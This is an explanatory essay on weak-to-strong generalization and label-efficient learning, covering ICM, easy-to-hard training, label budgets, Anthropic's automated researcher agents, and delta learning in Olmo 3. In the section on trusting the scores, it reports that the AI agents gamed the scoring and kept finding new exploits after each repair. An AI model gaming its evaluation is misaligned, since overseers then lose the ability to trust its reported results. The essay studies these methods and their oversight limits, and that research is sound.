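With zero-shot prompts, the same Llama models scored about 48% on the mathematics task, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA. A poor zero-shot score therefore doesn't prove that a model needs outside labels, and the prompting baselines in the OpenAI experiments may understate what those models could have done unaided.

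In the Alpaca experiment, each training label was one person's opinion, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. ICM predicted the majority vote better than a model trained on the individual opinions did. This is less impressive than "better than human labels" sounds, because the standard was still the majority's opinion.

The blog task is closer to the superhuman case. Five annotators got about 60% right on the test posts, and their labels for the training examples were 53.8% accurate, barely above chance. Prompting with those labels failed to bring out the model's ability, while ICM reached almost 80%. Correct labels existed because the bloggers had stated their gender. Such tasks are useful for research because people judge them badly but an answer key exists. They still can't show what happens when nobody has an answer key, and writing style may be a more accessible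 concept than the safety of complicated code.

ICM's success depends on more than label accuracy. Wen and colleagues also made sets of labels with random errors at the same rate as ICM's, and prompts with ICM's labels worked substantially better. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports a similar comparison on four datasets, including surveys of public opinion. ICM's labels beat equally accurate but less coherent labels on all four, by roughly eight points on two of the surveys. On one survey, prompts with 20 or 30 ICM labels did at least as well as prompts with the same number of correct labels.

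This seems to conflict with the experiments in which students learned patterned errors but not random ones. The number of labels probably explains part of the difference. Random errors average out over thousands of examples, but a prompt holds far fewer (160 for Alpaca). ICM's errors also fit the model's existing concept of the task, so they may do less to obscure which task people want done.

### A reward model without human labels

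Anthropic's researchers also used a scalable variant of ICM to train a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet, a frontier model in 2025. They wrote only the criterion, that one output is "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than another, and the pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of outputs. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on production-grade human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes.

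On average, the two assistants scored about the same. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and coding. A Claude 4 Opus reward model from Anthropic's production system scored them, and it was probably trained on human labels itself. So the experiment measures agreement with Anthropic's existing standard, and couldn't have shown whether an assistant surpassed that standard in ways the reward model didn't detect.

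In tests of the reward models themselves, how ICM compared with human supervision depended on the number of human labels. With Claude 4 Sonnet, ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels by 6% on average, but lost to training on 5,000 human labels. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, ICM beat 512 human labels by 15.2% and was even slightly ahead of 5,000. Wen and colleagues expect ICM to win on tasks where future models are broadly superhuman. In these tests, ICM instead did better relative to human labels with the weaker model, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

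Most of the reward models scored close to chance on two difficult test sets, one for chat and one for mathematics. The exception was Claude 4 Sonnet with 5,000 human labels, which scored 66%. Those labels evidently supplied something that ICM didn't elicit from the model, whether new knowledge or a clearer indication of what to look for.

ICM is label-efficient in the plainest sense because it can save money for a developer who lacks human labels. Wen and colleagues describe it as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision. If so, the weak supervisor was unnecessary on the tasks where ICM matches the performance of training on correct labels.

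### When the clearest concept is the wrong one

ICM can only find concepts that the model already associates with the task. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers poems that mention the sun. When the model had to pick the better poem without being told about this preference, ICM did no better than chance. People still need labels to communicate a preference that the model couldn't infer, unless they can state it in the instructions.

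Logical consistency doesn't solve the problem. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed this for an earlier method, contrast-consistent search, which looks inside a model for a feature that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Truth has this property, but so does the opinion of a character in the prompt, since a character who agrees with a statement should disagree with its negation. The paper proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition, and reports experiments in which such methods tend to pick up whichever feature is most prominent.

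ICM adds mutual predictability to avoid this problem, but labels that follow a prominent wrong concept can be highly predictable too. Canavan and colleagues' tests with misleading features, described earlier, included a related method that takes less compute than ICM. It labels examples with a prompt, puts the new labels into the next prompt and repeats. Earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's.

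Canavan and colleagues also tested two other difficulties, imbalanced data and questions without a definite answer. Someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples, so the imbalance tests used training sets of computer commands that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. In a set with no malicious commands, the clearest division has to be about something else. For questions without a definite answer, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements and checked whether the methods were confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics.

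All existing methods did significantly worse under these conditions than on ordinary datasets. Combining several predictors helped only sometimes. The good results on standard benchmarks therefore depend partly on balanced data, answerable questions and the absence of a more prominent concept. A person supervising a superhuman system couldn't count on any of these.

### A handful of correct labels

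In most ordinary settings, a developer can get at least a few correct labels. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked what weak labels add in that case. They trained RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, on eight language datasets with weak labels from sources such as keyword rules. They compared five training methods, some of which used several rounds of self-training or a second model to correct the labels.

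This resembles weak-to-strong generalization because a pretrained student learns from a crude supervisor. The students outperformed the weak labels, but only when the researchers had a clean validation set, a set of correctly labeled examples used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without one, students were barely better than the weak labels and sometimes worse.

Zhu and colleagues then trained the model directly on the validation examples, without the weak labels. This beat every elaborate method in almost all cases. When they reduced the number of correct labels, weak supervision did better only below a certain number, typically about ten per class. On IMDb film reviews, that is 20 correct labels, compared with 20,000 weak ones. For finding names in text, direct training sometimes needed more correct labels to win, up to 400 labelled sentences on one dataset.

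But weak labels were sometimes useful. Simply training the model on weak labels and then on correct ones worked about as well as the elaborate methods did when they also used the correct labels, even with as few as five correct labels per class. Robinson and colleagues analyse a similar two-step procedure in their theorem.

In OpenAI's weak-to-strong generalization experiments, the strong ceiling model seems to train on about as many correct labels as the weak supervisor. Training the strong model directly on the correct labels used to train the supervisor should therefore bring it close to the strong ceiling. Whenever PGR is below 1, using those labels to train a weak supervisor for the strong model was less effective than training the strong model on them directly.

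Burns and colleagues also combined weak and correct labels. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on the model's internal features with correct labels reached 72% accuracy. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the probe raised accuracy to 78%, because the weak labels had made the right answer easier to extract from the model's features. But fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%, so a developer with that many correct labels would have had no reason to use the weak ones.

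### Why tuning uses up labels

A method that trains only on weak labels can still depend on correct ones. Suppose a researcher saves 50 versions of the strong model during training and keeps the one that does best on 1,000 correctly labelled questions. The model never trained on those labels, but without them the researcher would probably have kept a worse version. The labels also cost money, and the model could have trained on them instead.

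Weak labels are a poor substitute for correct labels when choosing settings. Zhu and colleagues found that settings chosen on a weakly labelled validation set were no better than random settings. Burns and colleagues saw a milder case of the same problem when they used weak labels to decide when to stop training, which lowered PGR by 10 points.

The same problem had come up earlier in semi-supervised learning, where some methods trained on a few hundred labels but used thousands more for validation. Oliver and colleagues criticized this in 2018. Later researchers often fixed their settings in advance and used them on every dataset. Burns and colleagues similarly tuned on eight datasets and applied the same settings to the rest. People could do the same with a superhuman model by tuning on tasks they can check, but they would have to hope that the settings also suit tasks they can't.

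Even unsupervised methods can use correct labels in ways that are easy to miss. Some of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested find a direction inside the model that separates true statements from false ones, but don't determine which side is which. The researchers used the correct labels to choose the orientation that ranked the statements better. They also chose which layer to examine by how well contrast-consistent search did on ordinary mathematics problems. Wen and colleagues were stricter with ICM. They used no validation labels and adjusted α according to how fast the search was going.

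### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has $1,000, a correct label costs $10, and a weak label costs $1. The developer can buy 100 correct labels, 1,000 weak ones, or a mixture such as 50 correct and 500 weak. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured the best split for different budgets at this price ratio. Their experiments are perhaps the closest in weak-to-strong research to Zhu and colleagues' comparison.

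The strong model was Llama-3 8B, and the weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B. The strong model trained first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, though either stage could be skipped. Labels used for validation during tuning also counted towards the budget. The table gives the best accuracy on three commonsense tasks, with budgets converted to the units above.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Best accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Weak share of the labels at the best split |
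|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| 650 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| 2,570 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| 10,250 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| 40,970 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

The budget of 1,000 units falls between two rows. Its best split is probably all or mostly weak labels, which would give an accuracy between 70% and 77% without examples in the prompt. With 2,570 units, if 90% of the labels are weak, the budget buys roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, so about half of the money goes to each kind.

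Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes, based on averages over five tasks:

- **Quantity-dominant**, up to about 640 units. Even weak labels are too few to train the model fully, so all the money should go to weak labels.
- **Mixed**, from about 2,560 units to just under 10,240. There is enough money for the weak labels to teach most of what they can, after which a correct label is worth its higher price.
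- **Quality-dominant**, from about 10,240 units. The developer can afford enough correct labels and should buy nothing else.

So weak labels are worth paying for on these tasks, but only when the budget is small, and in the mixed regime they have to be combined with correct labels. The confidence loss, which produced the most striking results in the OpenAI experiments, wasn't particularly effective here.

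However, the price of a weak label leaves out the cost of training the supervisor. Qwen, the supervisor, had trained on 8,000 correct labels, which would cost 80,000 units, nearly twice the largest budget in the table. Anyone who had to pay for those labels would do better to train the strong model on them. The low price is realistic if the supervisor already exists, or if the weak labels represent labels from hurried people who need no such training.

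Weak labels seem to become less useful as models get larger. On a test of general knowledge, 256 or 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew but did bring out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from 2024, reached 92% with about ten correct labels, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying for GPT-4o-mini, but they caution that OpenAI's training may have made this test especially easy for it. If the pattern holds for later models, there will be less commercial reason to use weak labels as models improve, at least for tasks where a few correct labels are available.

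Mallen and Belrose describe their goal as lowering the cost of getting a capability out of a model, and they count weak-to-strong generalization as one way to do this. They have in mind tasks where a correct label is extremely expensive, such as finding subtle security flaws in unfamiliar software. On this view, supervising very capable systems is label-efficient learning with very expensive labels. This is reasonable as long as enough experts with enough time can produce a correct label. If they can't, no budget can buy one, and an experiment on budgets can only compare ways of using weak labels, not measure how accurate the resulting model is.

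### Correct labels for easy examples only

People who can't label a hard question can often label an easier one. In easy-to-hard generalization, researchers train the strong model on correct labels for easy examples and test it on hard ones. Burns and colleagues point out that this is a semi-supervised problem in which only the easy examples have labels. In the usual semi-supervised problem, though, the labelled examples are representative of the whole set. Easy-to-hard generalization is more like training a spam filter when the user has marked only the most obvious spam.

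If a college-level physics question takes an expert to label and a third-grade question doesn't, the same budget buys many more labels for third-grade questions. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that even a developer who cares only about hard questions can do better by buying easy data, if labels for hard questions cost more or contain more errors.

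They scored this with a measure similar to PGR, but the baseline is a model without supervision on the task instead of a weak supervisor. If that model gets 50% of hard questions right, and training raises this to 70% with hard questions or 66% with easy ones, then easy data recover 16 of 20 points, or 80% of the gap. In their experiments, easy data recovered 70–100% of the gap. This baseline avoids the weakness of PGR in the prompting example above, because a model that learned nothing from its labels scores 0.

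The OpenAI chess experiments suggest that the recovered share may fall when the gap in difficulty gets large enough. The puzzles came from Lichess, a website that rates each puzzle's difficulty by how well people do on it. Burns and colleagues trained models on up to 50,000 easy puzzles with correct solutions, trying maximum ratings between 800 and 1300. The trained models beat their own zero-shot play on the test set as a whole, and often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On hard puzzles, rated 2000 or more, they did no better than zero-shot play and sometimes slightly worse. All the labels were correct, so label errors can't explain the failure.

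Language tasks gave a more hopeful result. Burns and colleagues rated an example's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably get it right, and kept the number of training examples constant. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder examples, but large models trained only on easy ones often did well. In another test, GPT-4 rated the difficulty, and students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of examples did very well on the harder questions. These ratings may have been noisy, so some of the "easy" examples may have been hard. For instance, GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as difficult, although the extra context can make them easier.

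Easy examples may not fully replace hard ones, even in ordinary training. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on easy problems, hard problems or both. Training on both worked best across all the test questions, and the model had difficulty generalizing from easy problems to hard ones and from hard to easy. Reinforcement learning on hard problems alone did much worse than on easy problems or on all of them. A developer who can afford labels at every level of difficulty therefore has reason to buy them.

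If people supervising a superhuman model label only the examples they can judge correctly, the training labels contain no human errors for the model to imitate, which is a clear advantage over weak labels. But the supervisors have to know which examples those are, and people are sometimes confident in wrong answers.

Correct labels on easy examples also can't separate truth from human opinion. Suppose reviewers judge every short program correctly but miss certain flaws in long ones. On short programs, "this code is safe" and "a reviewer would call this code safe" are true in exactly the same cases, so a student can fit the labels perfectly by learning either rule. The rules give different answers only on long programs, where weak labels would favour the reviewer's rule. If the student is trained only on the easy labels, the result depends on which rule it learns more easily.

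Experiments can test this only on hard questions whose answers someone already knows. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that people couldn't label reliably with any amount of effort, such as unsolved scientific problems. They also can't rule out that their models memorized answers to the hard questions during pretraining, which would be another case of leakage.

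Canavan and colleagues combined labels for easy examples with unsupervised elicitation. The unsupervised part looks for concepts that stand out in the hard examples, and the labels, which are for statements comparing the size of two numbers, help exclude the wrong concepts. They compare the idea to semi-supervised learning, except that the labelled and unlabelled examples differ in difficulty rather than in number. The combination sometimes beat either approach alone, but it was no more reliable than the other methods when a misleading concept was prominent, the data were unbalanced or some questions had no answer.

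## What automated researchers found when they searched for methods

People who knew the older fields devised most of the methods described so far, so the family resemblance may reflect their training more than the problem itself. A wide search for new methods would be a fairer test. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported such a search, carried out at Anthropic by AI agents. (Jiaxin Wen and Jan Leike, two of the authors, had also worked on ICM.)

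### The search

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel. Each had its own workspace and working versions of earlier methods, and all of them shared a forum for posting findings and a store of code. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as examining the student's internals or reweighting the data. After that, the agents decided what to try. In development runs, agents had done worse when given a fixed workflow.

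The weak supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the strong student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. The two differ a lot in ability. A fine-tuning run takes less than two hours, so the agents could test many ideas. The three tasks were choosing the better of two chat replies, judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and judging whether a program is correct. Each task had one test set that resembled the training data and another that differed from it. For code, the second set had harder problems.

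For comparison, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task: plain training on weak labels, training on only the most confident weak labels, a form of unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best PGR they got was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time, at a cost of about $18,000.

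This is close to the reward modeling task on which plain fine-tuning recovered roughly 10% of the gap in 2023. A method that really recovered 97% would matter for safety and would also interest any developer who pays people to compare chat replies.

### The methods and their older relatives

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, but they don't identify the method that scored 0.97. The best of the five, with a PGR of 0.93, works as follows.

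1. It applies contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and three co-authors had introduced in 2022, to find a feature inside the student whose verdict flips when the two replies change places. The weak labels then decide which verdict means "better".
2. It trains the student briefly on the weak labels, with many examples on which the feature and the supervisor agree and few on which they disagree.
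3. It makes small random changes to some of the student's weights and moves towards the changes that make its answers more confident and more consistent across the two orders. This trial-and-error procedure is called an evolution strategy, and here it uses no labels at all.
4. It does all this from 16 random starting points and combines the 16 students' answers.

Most of the parts are already known, though their combination may be new. The third step is essentially entropy minimization plus the usual semi-supervised reward for consistent answers, and the evolution strategy is another way to optimize such a score. These scores still have a known weakness, which is that a student can be perfectly confident and consistent by always preferring the longer reply.

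Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the supervisor as a noisy channel that turns some right answers into wrong labels. Before any training, it prompts the student to judge each pair, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates how often the supervisor errs and uses Bayes' rule to combine the student's judgments with the supervisor's labels.

Suppose the question is whether a statement is true. The student gives "true" a probability of 0.8, but the supervisor says "false". The supervisor says "true" for 70% of true statements and 30% of false ones, so it says "false" for 30% of true statements and 70% of false ones. The probability that the statement is true is then

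(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The student trains on 0.63 instead of the supervisor's "false". If the supervisor were right 90% of the time on both kinds of statement, the result would be 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31, which is closer to "false" than to "true".

Unlike the confidence loss, this method treats the supervisor's labels as more reliable on some examples than on others. It estimates the supervisor's error rates from how confident the supervisor is, which answer the student favors, how consistent the student's answers are across wordings, and whether the student and supervisor agree. After training, the method uses the student's new predictions to help re-estimate the error rates and the labels, for two rounds in all. Alternating between the two estimates is called expectation-maximization, a standard way to handle noisy labels.

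The method isn't given the supervisor's error rate and has to estimate it largely by comparing the supervisor's labels with the student's predictions. If the student is confidently wrong about some kind of question, the method may count the supervisor's correct labels as errors and replace them.

A third approach (PGR 0.75) keeps only half of the weak labels. It represents each example by the student's embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It gives an example priority if a simple classifier can predict its weak label from the embedding, if its nearest neighbours have the same label, if many other examples have similar embeddings, or if the supervisor is moderately confident in the label.

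This idea, which Wen and colleagues cite as an example of an "alien" one, seems similar to older work. Graph smoothing also assumes that neighbours share labels, and the code for EleutherAI's experiments already included filters that used nearest neighbours and probes. Preferring predictable labels could also backfire, because errors that can be imitated are predictable too.

The confidence curriculum (0.68) is much simpler. The student trains for two epochs on the half of the examples where the supervisor is most confident, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate. Starting with cleaner data is a familiar idea, and Jeon and colleagues similarly begin with examples on which several supervisors agree. The size of the gain is odd, because training on confident weak labels was one of the four methods that the two authors had tuned, and none of those scored above 0.23. A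 second phase at a lower learning rate seems unlikely to triple the score by itself, so better tuning or luck in the scoring may explain part of the difference.

The last of the five methods (0.62) tracks how much the student's loss on each example falls during training. A small fall suggests that the label is noisy, so the method moves it towards 0.5. The labels come from copies of the student trained on other parts of the data, which makes this a kind of self-training.

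### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to mathematics and code, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned result for code. The other method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

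The method failed on code because it relies heavily on the answers the student gives before any training, and these are much worse for code than for mathematics. It therefore helps most on tasks the student already does well, and a supervisor without correct labels would have trouble telling which tasks those are.

A harder test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training infrastructure, with a dataset of preferences about the helpfulness of chat replies. The best configuration improved the held-out evaluation score by 0.5 points, which is within noise. Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. But Wen and colleagues say it used the noisy-channel method, which scored 0.78, so it is unknown how the method that scored 0.97 would perform at production scale.

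Wen and colleagues attribute the weak result to the model's initial predictions, which were not confident enough to correct many labels. In the formula above, if the student gives "true" a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.8 and the supervisor's label is again "false", the combined probability of "true" is 0.165 / 0.48, or about 0.34. The supervisor's label then stands even if it is wrong, and the student learns from much the same labels as in plain fine-tuning.

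Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they asked it only for a one-word choice between A and B, without letting it reason first. This is plausible because ICM had produced a good reward model from the same Claude model without any human labels, so the pretrained model evidently had usable knowledge about helpfulness. Wen and colleagues also conclude more broadly that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data on which they were found. The gains may not carry over to models and data without those features.

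### How far to trust the scores

The agents never received the correct labels directly, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR computed from those labels. The correct labels thus shaped the choice of methods throughout the search, and Wen and colleagues concede that their test set was essentially a validation set.

Choosing the best of many scores also inflates the result. Suppose an agent tries 100 variants that all have a true PGR of 0.5, and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of them will score about 0.75 on average, although it is no better than the rest. The 0.94 on mathematics is good evidence that the top method was more than lucky. In the later stages of the search, PGR also kept rising while the methods became no more complicated, which suggests the agents weren't just adding tricks to fit one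 dataset.

Some other high scores had little to do with weak supervision. Agents found patterns in the datasets, especially in mathematics and code, that let them do well without using either the weak labels or the student's knowledge, so the main search used only the chat task. In mathematics and code, methods that exploited these patterns did well even on the second, different test sets. Since an unfamiliar test set isn't enough to expose this problem, Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets. Agents also gamed the scoring. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified such entries, but none of the authors had predicted them, and the agents found new ways to game the scoring after each repair.

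The method that scored 0.93 combines 16 students, and combining models often improves accuracy whatever labels they trained on. If the ceiling was the score of a single student trained on correct labels, part of the recovered gap came from combining students. The OpenAI team had the same problem with generative fine-tuning and raised its ceiling to account for it.

The human result is also easy to overinterpret. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a survey of similar experiments, describes it as a "bounded human comparison". The two authors tuned four known methods for a week, while the agents could invent methods and had 800 hours. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have put in 112 hours. The comparison shows that the agents made more progress, but not whether they had better ideas or just more attempts.

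No other group appears to have repeated the search and reported a PGR. The closest follow-up is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic presents as building on the April experiment. Its agents looked for training methods to correct ten faults in models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each fault, the agents optimized three to five benchmarks at once, with another benchmark hidden from them. The combined score fell to zero if any of the benchmarks they were optimizing failed to improve.

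The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the results did not generalize. The April scores may not generalize either, because they came from optimizing one measure on one task, although the test data for that task had several sources.

### What the search adds to the charge

The search gives the sceptic further evidence that weak-to-strong generalization and label-efficient learning use the same methods. All five methods described select, reweight or correct weak labels, using tools that existed before 2023. In a second run, the agents got no starting directions and soon converged on a few ideas such as self-training, one of the oldest ways of learning from fewer labels. They still achieved nearly three times the human PGR.

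But the agents were biased towards existing methods, because they learned machine learning from the published literature and, in the April study, also started with working copies of earlier methods. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used the same basic approach, which built on one well-known earlier paper. When a judge model rejected ideas that weren't novel enough, the winning methods became more original and did at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate behavioural audit, the more original method did much better on one fault and worse on another. The April agents may well have left useful methods untried, so the fact that they mostly rediscovered old ones is only weak evidence that nothing else would work.

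The evidence that these methods have direct commercial value is weaker than a PGR of 0.97 suggests. One production trial of one method showed no clear benefit, but it was too limited to show that the methods are useless. The search also cost $18,000, which would buy 1,800 correct labels at the $10 per label in the earlier budget example. A developer could spread that cost over many models if the resulting method kept working, but the failures on code and on Claude Sonnet 4 make this doubtful for now.

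The August follow-up had more success with a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the corrected model, trained on about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Chen and colleagues note that published training pipelines for open models use 100 to 1,000 times as much data, but caution that their result covers only the ten faults. The experiment didn't train on a weak model's labels, so it provides little evidence about the methods from April. It does show that an automated search for safer training can also reduce the amount of data needed.

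Because the search relies on PGR, people can run it only on tasks they can check. Anthropic hopes to get past this limit. It suggests that if the agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many domains, developers could use those methods to train agents to judge research tasks that have no clear measure of success.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is a reply from the UK's AI Security Institute to plans of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such judgements would be reliable. In the April study, people chose the measure and agents optimized it. People must still decide what a high PGR on chat preferences implies about supervising a superhuman model, and they can't check that decision by experiment until such a model exists. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually choose the measures too. A flaw in one of those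 measures would then affect every method selected with it, and human reviewers might find it harder to spot than a flaw in a measure people had designed.

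## Use of weak supervision in ordinary model training

Burns and colleagues expected their research to be useful before anyone builds a superhuman model. Aligning current models would be more convenient if developers could align GPT-4 with only weak human supervision, or with supervision from a GPT-3-level model. They propose, as one milestone, teaching GPT-4 to follow instructions using only GPT-3-level supervision. If that worked well without any people involved, alignment would be much simpler and cheaper. If the findings never helped with present-day models, Burns and colleagues would take that as a sign that the research was misdirected.

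But they don't think usefulness is enough. They warn that alignment researchers often prioritize it over finding methods that will still work on superhuman models, and they call their own methods proofs of concept, which they don't recommend deploying.

The sceptic can therefore quote the OpenAI team to show that cheaper training was one of the hopes. The production trial with Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear benefit, but other researchers have trained strong models on weaker models' output with no safety aim, mainly because the output is cheap.

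### Solutions from a cheaper model

A common way to improve a model's mathematical ability is to collect problems with known answers, have a model write many solutions, keep those that reach the right answer, and train on them. Developers usually get the solutions from a strong model. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) asked in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* whether sampling from a strong model is the best use of a fixed compute budget.

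The computation needed to write a solution grows roughly in proportion to the model's size. One solution from Gemma2-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, takes about as much computation as three from Gemma2-9B. Suppose the large model solves a problem 40% of the time and the small one 25%. With three attempts, the small model produces at least one correct solution with probability 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%.

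On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smaller model reached the right answer on 11% more of the problems when it generated three solutions per problem to the larger model's one, and on 6% more when it generated 30 to the larger model's 10. It also produced many more distinct correct solutions per problem. But when the researchers checked 50 solutions from each model, 7% more of the smaller model's solutions reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

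Bansal and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma2-27B on the small model's solutions and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on Gemma2-27B's own solutions. Training on the small model's data gave relative gains of 5.8% at the low compute budget and 4.3% at the high one. On easier, grade-school problems, the gains were 1.2% and 1.5%. When both models contributed the same number of solutions, the small model's data were worse. They suspect that earlier researchers preferred strong models because they had compared equal numbers of samples instead of equal amounts of compute.

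The study also compared training data from two commercial models at equal cost. In August 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 35 times as much per word as Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemma models trained on 35 Flash solutions per problem did 11% to 32% better than those trained on one Pro solution. Even training on five Flash solutions, at about a seventh of the cost, worked better than training on one from Pro. This part of the study is ordinary distillation, though, because the Gemma models are smaller than Flash.

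The answer key matters a great deal in this method. At least 65% of the Gemma solutions were wrong before filtering. When Bansal and colleagues trained on all the solutions, or had a language model remove those it judged wrong, the larger Gemma's data gave slightly better results. Flash's data still beat Pro's in both cases. On programming problems, where they filtered solutions with unit tests, the results depended on the student and the budget.

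In the main experiments, the weak model supplies the reasoning, and correct labels are used to select which of it the student is trained on. The method saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of correct labels needed. Bansal and colleagues say that it closely follows STaR, a 2022 method for training a model on its own successful solutions, so it descends from self-training. They cite the OpenAI paper as related work and call their own version "weak-to-strong improvement". They say the aims differ, since weak-to-strong research tries to recover what the strong model can already do, while they want to make it more capable.

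### Preference pairs from two weak models

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is an alternative to RLHF that uses less compute and needs no separate reward model. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the starting model. Developers usually try to make the preferred answers as good as possible. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that the difference in quality between the two answers (the delta) can be enough to improve the model, even if both answers are worse than what the model would write itself.

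Their simplest experiment used bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, normally averaged 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. Training the model to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The student evidently learned from the pairs whether to use more or fewer headings, but the pairs contained no information about when to stop.

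The larger test started from Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. Its preference data consist of answers from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, which GPT-4o scored at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter student, but had one small model write all the preferred answers and an even smaller one write all the rejected answers, without a judge to score them. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

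| Preference data | Model that wrote the preferred answers | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Various strong models | 63.0 |

The best weak pair matched the original data, and generating the answers took about 6% of the computation. Relabelling the same pairs with GPT-4o did not improve results on average (62.9). GPT-4o's labels matched the rule "the larger model's answer is better" on 80.5% of pairs, so model size served as a weak label that required no annotation.

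The word "weak" fits Qwen 2.5 3B only loosely, since it is about as good as the student on average and scored 63.1 on MATH against the student's 31.2. Some of the student's improvement on MATH, to 42.6, may therefore be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The instruction-following results are clearer, because the student rose from 71.3 to 78.6 on IFEval although the model that wrote the preferred answers scored only 64.0. This is fairly close to the milestone that Burns and colleagues proposed, except that the student had already trained on human-written and GPT-4o answers. Someone had also paid to train the small Qwen models to follow instructions.

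Geng and colleagues also built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Students improved as the quality gap between the paired models grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The student got worse when trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of the 32-billion or 14-billion one. In both cases, even the rejected answers came from a model much stronger than the student, so training may have taught it to avoid good answers.

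A theorem for linear classifiers explains why two teachers can improve a student that is more accurate than either. Training moves the student's parameters in the direction of the better teacher's parameters minus the worse teacher's. The better teacher's parameters are closer in direction to the correct ones, so the difference points partly towards them. Errors that both teachers share cancel out. The remaining errors do harm mainly if they match the student's own, which is unlikely for random directions in a large space. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs would help in more than 2,000 dimensions. Real language models learn from similar text, so their errors may overlap more than random ones would. Training for too long also lets the teachers' errors outweigh the benefit.

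### Olmo 3

Delta learning was soon used to train a released model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with the delta learning paper, describes a family of fully open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, had already learned from worked solutions by other models, and further fine-tuning on solutions from Qwen3 32B made it worse. The team therefore paired these solutions with much poorer ones from Qwen3 0.6B and trained the model on the contrast between them, using 200,000 prompts.

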